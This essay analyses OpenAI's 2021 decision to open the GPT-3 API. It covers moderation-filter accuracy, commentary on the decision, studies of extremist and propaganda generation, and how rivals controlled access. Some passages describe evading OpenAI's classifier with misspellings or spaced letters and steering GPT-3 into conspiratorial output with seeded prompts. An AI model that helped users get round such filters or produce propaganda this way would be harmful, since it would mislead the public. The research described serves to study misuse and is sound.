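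They do show why a filter of this kind is hard to build. In a set of 100,000 texts where 0.17% are hateful, a hypothetical filter might catch 90% of the hateful ones and wrongly flag 5% of the rest.

| | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 153 | 4,992 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 94,838 |
| Total | 170 | 99,830 |

The filter raises 5,145 flags, and only 153 of them, about 3%, are right. Harmless texts outnumber hateful ones by nearly 600 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless texts instead of 5%, about 23% of its flags would be right, a far bigger gain than it would get from catching every hateful text. A filter that looks for all undesired content at once would also do better. With 3.4% of texts undesired and the original hypothetical error rates, about 39% of its flags would be right.

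Whether 3% is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If the nursery's program requests another answer from GPT-3, a wrong flag costs a fraction of a cent and causes a short delay. If the company bans the customer or has an employee read their conversation, as Latitude did, a wrong flag does real damage. An inaccurate filter could therefore be quite useful to developers but still be a poor basis for automatic enforcement.

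### The successor's strengths and weak spots

Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments. They used a score that rises as a classifier catches more of the bad texts and makes fewer wrong flags, up to a maximum of 1. On hateful text in OpenAI's own test set, the new classifier scored 0.80 and Perspective 0.69. On a set of toxic comments from Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.93 and Perspective 0.98. As the researchers expected, each tool did better on text labelled by its own maker's definitions. OpenAI's classifier also scored higher on two outside sets of hate speech, which is more impressive because neither company had designed them.

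The new classifier still had some of the old filter's faults. An early version classified the words "black women" on their own as hateful with high confidence. The researchers reduced this bias by training on matched examples, in which an insult about an ethnic group counted as hateful and the same insult about a black blanket did not. They couldn't eliminate it, and the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score. The classifier was also weak on misspellings and on words with spaces between the letters, which people could easily use to evade it. Only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English, so Cosmin might not have had much better results with it.

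OpenAI's filter did worse in an independent test. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) tested several filters on 3,000 language model responses to prompts about serious dangers. OpenAI's classified 81% of the safe responses correctly but only 29% of the unsafe ones. It caught 4% of the unsafe responses about scams and none of those about illegal items, two subjects for which it had no category. It also caught none of the unsafe responses about physical harm, although it had a category for violence. The test was harder than ordinary traffic because advice on hurting someone can be calm and polite, with none of the words a classifier learns to associate with violence.

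At launch the endpoint covered sexual, hateful and violent text and text promoting self-harm. A harassment category was still in development, and there was no category for political content, spam, deception or malware. Nine months after the November 2021 rules banned nine kinds of content, developers still had no ready-made OpenAI classifier for five of them.

Adler said that OpenAI later found ways to train safer behaviour into the models themselves, so developers had less filtering and regenerating to do. OpenAI's *Moderation* says the moderation endpoint is still free in 2026 and now accepts images as well as text. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports better accuracy across forty languages for a 2024 version. Developers can now request moderation scores in the same call that generates a response, but they still decide what to do with them.

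## How observers judged the wider access

Most commentary on the end of the waitlist came from the trade press, and most of the outsiders it quoted were industry analysts. AI researchers had written a good deal about GPT-3's dangers, but hardly any seem to have published, in late 2021 or 2022, a judgement of this decision.

Some coverage also got basic facts wrong. *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021), an article on the news site Voicebot, referred to people "wishing to download and use" the API. Nobody could download GPT-3, and OpenAI's safety argument depended on that. IT Pro's headline gave GPT-3 the reputation of its predecessor, GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back in February 2019 over fears of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", according to the statement quoted in Black Hat's *Disinformation At Scale Using GPT-3 Maliciously For Information Operations* (2021).

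### What the analysts liked and disliked

The three analysts who spoke to AIwire all approved of the move. Kobielus called OpenAI's support for responsible AI "impressively comprehensive", which fairly describes how many kinds of abuse the rules covered, but he offered no evidence that the safeguards worked. Rob Enderle of the Enderle Group worried about AI that might "go rogue" and was glad that OpenAI took the threat seriously, though the 2021 safeguards dealt with the more modest problems of people misusing a text generator and the model producing abuse by accident. Bill Weinberg, an open source strategist at Linux Pundit, took the opening as a sign that OpenAI was confident in its model and its ability to compete. He also welcomed the benefits to developers and researchers, which are a reason to want wider access but have no bearing on whether it was safe.

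Kobielus also questioned how OpenAI chose the supported countries, and he thought the ban on sexual content was too broad. He pointed out that *Ulysses* and *Lady Chatterley's Lover* had once been banned for similar material, and he didn't want modern censors to be able to cite OpenAI's rule. He read the rule correctly, since it exempted sex education and wellness but not literature. But the comparison with book bans goes too far, because censors kept readers from finished novels, while a novelist whom OpenAI turned away could still write the scene herself.

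Weinberg complained that OpenAI had abandoned its early commitment to open source. He praised the intent of the content guidelines but said they would not meet the standards of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. He was right, because that definition requires a licence to allow every kind of use. OpenAI therefore could not have satisfied him without giving up its rules against harassment and spam.

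IT Pro was unsure whether OpenAI would still review each project. It also could not find out how the company planned to police the API now that anyone could sign up, and OpenAI did not explain this in its announcement.

In 2020, the AI newsletter Dynamically Typed had proposed a stricter standard, arguing that OpenAI had to solve the problems of racist and sexist output before it could responsibly release the model beyond a few trusted partners. OpenAI did not meet that standard in November 2021, since even its later InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias. But the standard may be too strict. Nobody had removed bias from a large language model, so the standard would have kept GPT-3 closed indefinitely, even for uses where a biased sentence does little harm.

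### Was it about money?

Axios described the end of the waitlist as another step in OpenAI's change from a nonprofit research centre into a company that sells its technology, and expected the move to help the business grow. This is hard to dispute, since OpenAI had listed revenue among its reasons for building the API, and more developers meant more customers.

OpenAI's commercial motive affects how far outsiders should trust its private judgement. The company stood to gain from concluding that it could catch misuse, and it asked the public to accept that conclusion with almost no figures. The motive doesn't show that the safeguards were inadequate, since a company can make money from a product that is safe enough.

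Some OpenAI researchers had objected earlier to the timing of the API. Adler joined the company just before a group of colleagues left to found its rival Anthropic. He told The Cognitive Revolution that, as he understood it, they thought OpenAI had commercialized its technology before it was responsible to do so, partly because it lacked the technical means to govern how people used it. He warned that his account was secondhand. The complaint was also about the original launch, and OpenAI had another year to improve its controls before it ended the waitlist.

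### Extremism and disinformation

VentureBeat was more sceptical than most outlets, and set two studies of GPT-3 against OpenAI's claim of progress on safety.

*The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020), from the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, describes tests of GPT-3 with prompts based on far-right material. Plain questions about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, produced neutral answers, including that there was no evidence that its anonymous source was a military intelligence official. When the researchers put three conspiratorial answers at the top of the prompt and asked again, GPT-3 described the source as a high-level government insider. It also continued threads from a neo-Nazi forum and imitated the manifestos of mass murderers. The researchers had needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training to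 make GPT-2 write such manifestos, but with GPT-3 they needed only a paragraph or so as an example.

McGuffie and Newhouse's study is good evidence that GPT-3 could imitate extremists. They took their samples from the first or second attempt at each prompt rather than picking the best of hundreds, though they didn't report how often GPT-3 succeeded. The study is weak evidence that the text would persuade anyone, because they didn't test it on an audience. They judged it instead by features that earlier research had linked to radicalization, such as building a strong group identity.

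They also judged OpenAI more favorably than VentureBeat's summary suggests. They called its preventive measures strong and worried more about copies of GPT-3 without safeguards. However, they wrote this in September 2020, when OpenAI still approved every user, so their praise applied to a system that included the waitlist. They also noted that anyone with access to a hosted model needed no technical skill to steer it.

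In the second study, *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (May 2021), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried GPT-3 on six tasks from disinformation campaigns. It was best at producing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It also did fairly well at expanding a headline into a story and at rewriting news articles with a new slant. It easily copied the style of QAnon posts, but Vice reported that, for ethical reasons, the researchers did not test these on the public. For the last two tasks, aiming divisive messages at particular groups and changing people's minds, a person worked with the model and chose among its outputs.

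CSET tested GPT-3's persuasiveness on 1,171 Americans, who found its statements at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, according to IFLScience's *AI writes false news remarkably well with little human input*. The share of people opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 wrote and the researchers selected. The survey did not cover longer articles. Ben Buchanan, one of the researchers, told Wired that GPT-3 did not seem able to reliably write persuasive pieces much longer than a tweet.

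The Next Web's *GPT-3's ability to 'write disinformation' is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) denied that GPT-3 could dupe people with misinformation. A later experiment counts against that view and suggests that Buchanan was too cautious about longer text. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021, a month after OpenAI ended the waitlist. They took six articles from real propaganda campaigns linked to Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics. They then asked people whether they agreed with each article's main claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

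| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from better-written prompts | 52.7% |

The bottom row overstates how well GPT-3 would do in practice, because the researchers used the survey results to choose the best articles, and a propagandist would have to guess. The rest of the table is still worrying, because plain davinci, which OpenAI had just made available to anyone in a supported country, came within four percentage points of professional propaganda with almost no human help. The effect might fade, since people answered soon after reading and few of them probably held firm opinions on Syrian medical supplies.

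None of these experiments measured misuse of a monitored API. The Middlebury and Georgetown researchers had OpenAI's permission to use GPT-3, so they didn't have to get past its controls, and they were not testing whether monitoring would catch a propagandist. They also didn't have to spread the text, and CSET thought the best defence was to target the fake accounts that distribute disinformation, because GPT-3's writing is so hard to tell from a person's. OpenAI told Wired that it reviewed every production use of GPT-3 and monitored for misuse, but only the monitoring could catch a propagandist working in the Playground.

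One well-documented case of misuse came two years later. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site that was part of a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 the site mostly copied articles from other outlets. It then began using AI to rewrite them with a slant against Ukraine and the Democrats, and published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. Readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The operators carelessly published notes from the model, including one that attributed an article to OpenAI's GPT-3.

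OpenAI evidently failed to prevent this, and a Russian operation used its models even though Russia wasn't on its list of supported countries in 2021. Blaming the end of the waitlist would be unfair, because the researchers don't know how the operators got access, and by 2023 they could have used ChatGPT. An organized group with a plausible cover story might also have passed OpenAI's vetting in 2021. The case is better evidence of how hard it is to monitor for misuse, since a request to rewrite a news story in a cynical tone looks much like ordinary editing.

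### Control over users and control over uses

In January 2022 Shevlane divided the controls on an AI system into two groups, which is a more useful way to think about the decision than asking whether GPT-3 was "open" or "closed". Controls on modification and reproduction prevent people from altering the model or making their own version without the restrictions. Use controls limit what people can do with the model as it is, and can apply to particular kinds of user or particular kinds of use. For example, a laboratory that prints DNA to order could accept only approved customers, or accept anyone and check every sequence they asked for.

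OpenAI relaxed its control over who could use GPT-3 but kept its controls on what people used it for and on copying the model. It also lost some information about intended uses, because people had described their plans when they joined the waitlist.

Shevlane described the gated system, in which approved users had access, and did not assess the end of the waitlist. He considered the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI developers, who may have a commercial interest in their own decisions. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also argued that handing out a technology doesn't necessarily spread power. If everybody can buy handcuffs, the police benefit most, because they have the legal authority to arrest people. Shevlane also distinguished between letting many people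 use a technology and giving them a say in how the developer designs and deploys it.

By that distinction, ending the waitlist let more people use GPT-3 but gave them no more say over it. Shevlane's first reply describes something governments could have done but mostly hadn't. OpenAI alone decided whom to admit in 2020 and, in 2021, to stop checking applicants. His handcuffs analogy also fits surveillance software better than GPT-3, which could be valuable to a small business or a student with no particular authority over anyone.

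### Pressure from rivals

In August 2021, three months before OpenAI ended its waitlist, the Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a language model slightly larger than GPT-3, and let anyone sign up. Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director before he moved to Anthropic, contrasted this with OpenAI's gated access in *Import AI 262* (Clark, 2021). He noted that AI21 said little about tools for making its model safer. The company's main precautions were a cap on how much text people could generate and manual approval for large-scale use.

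Microsoft was much stricter with the same GPT-3 models in its Azure OpenAI Service, which it announced in November 2021, shortly before OpenAI dropped the waitlist. According to Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*, only invited customers with well-defined uses could join at first, and Microsoft would give them filters and monitor for abuse.

| Service | Who could start | What the company still had to approve |
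|---|---|---|
| AI21 Studio, August 2021 | Anyone who signed up | Applications with production-scale traffic |
| Azure OpenAI Service, November 2021 | Customers Microsoft invited | Access itself, for a well-defined use |
| OpenAI API, from 18 November 2021 | Anyone in a supported country | Applications that showed output to more than five people |

OpenAI's new terms were closer to AI21's than to those of its own partner. They were still stricter than AI21's, because OpenAI required approval for quite small applications, while AI21 mainly looked at volume.

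Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that when another developer allowed a use without a particular safeguard, this was "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI would allow it too. If people can already do something elsewhere, the reasoning goes, one more company allowing it adds little risk. He thought this was reasonable but feared a race to the bottom. OpenAI might drop a rule because AI21 never had it, and AI21 might then drop another because OpenAI had become more relaxed. Each step may add little risk, but both companies could end up with rules that neither would have chosen at the start.

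Adler was talking about rules on uses and didn't say that competition led OpenAI to end the waitlist. AI21 Labs' launch three months earlier makes it plausible that competition played some part, but OpenAI had intended to widen access since 2020 and may well have done so without a rival. AI21 later named Latitude, the maker of AI Dungeon, as a customer. Looser rules may have attracted Latitude, which had been in a dispute with OpenAI over filters, but the benefits AI21 mentioned were scale and lower costs.

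A company could resist the pressure, at least for a while, as Microsoft did. In February 2022 it still offered access by invitation only, according to its *OpenAI Service* page. It began taking applications that May, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft invites access to Azure OpenAI Service, GPT-3*, and customers still had to apply in January 2023, according to Microsoft's *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service expands access*. However, Microsoft was selling to large businesses, which are used to paperwork. Its caution also did little to keep GPT-3 from malicious users, because they could go to OpenAI, whose API Microsoft recommended on the February 2022 page to people who wanted GPT-3.

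The possibility of free copies further weakened the case for strict control. Buchanan told Axios (*The disinformation threat from text-generating AI*, 2021) that open-source versions of GPT-3 would probably appear and make it much harder to lock the technology down. This limits what a waitlist can achieve, but there is still a case for keeping one until those versions are as good and as easy to use as GPT-3, because the delay gives social media companies time to improve their defences.

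OpenAI's best reply to the charge of a race to the bottom is that a developer learns things from wider use that it can't learn in a laboratory. OpenAI wrote in March 2022 that it had learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone, and the misuse it found did differ from what it had feared. But it had learned much of this while the waitlist was in place, and Microsoft also expected to learn from its invited customers. A company should learn more about deliberate abuse from open sign-up, because people who expect to fail vetting may never apply. Some of the misuse harms the public, which is a good reason for the company to publish what it learns.
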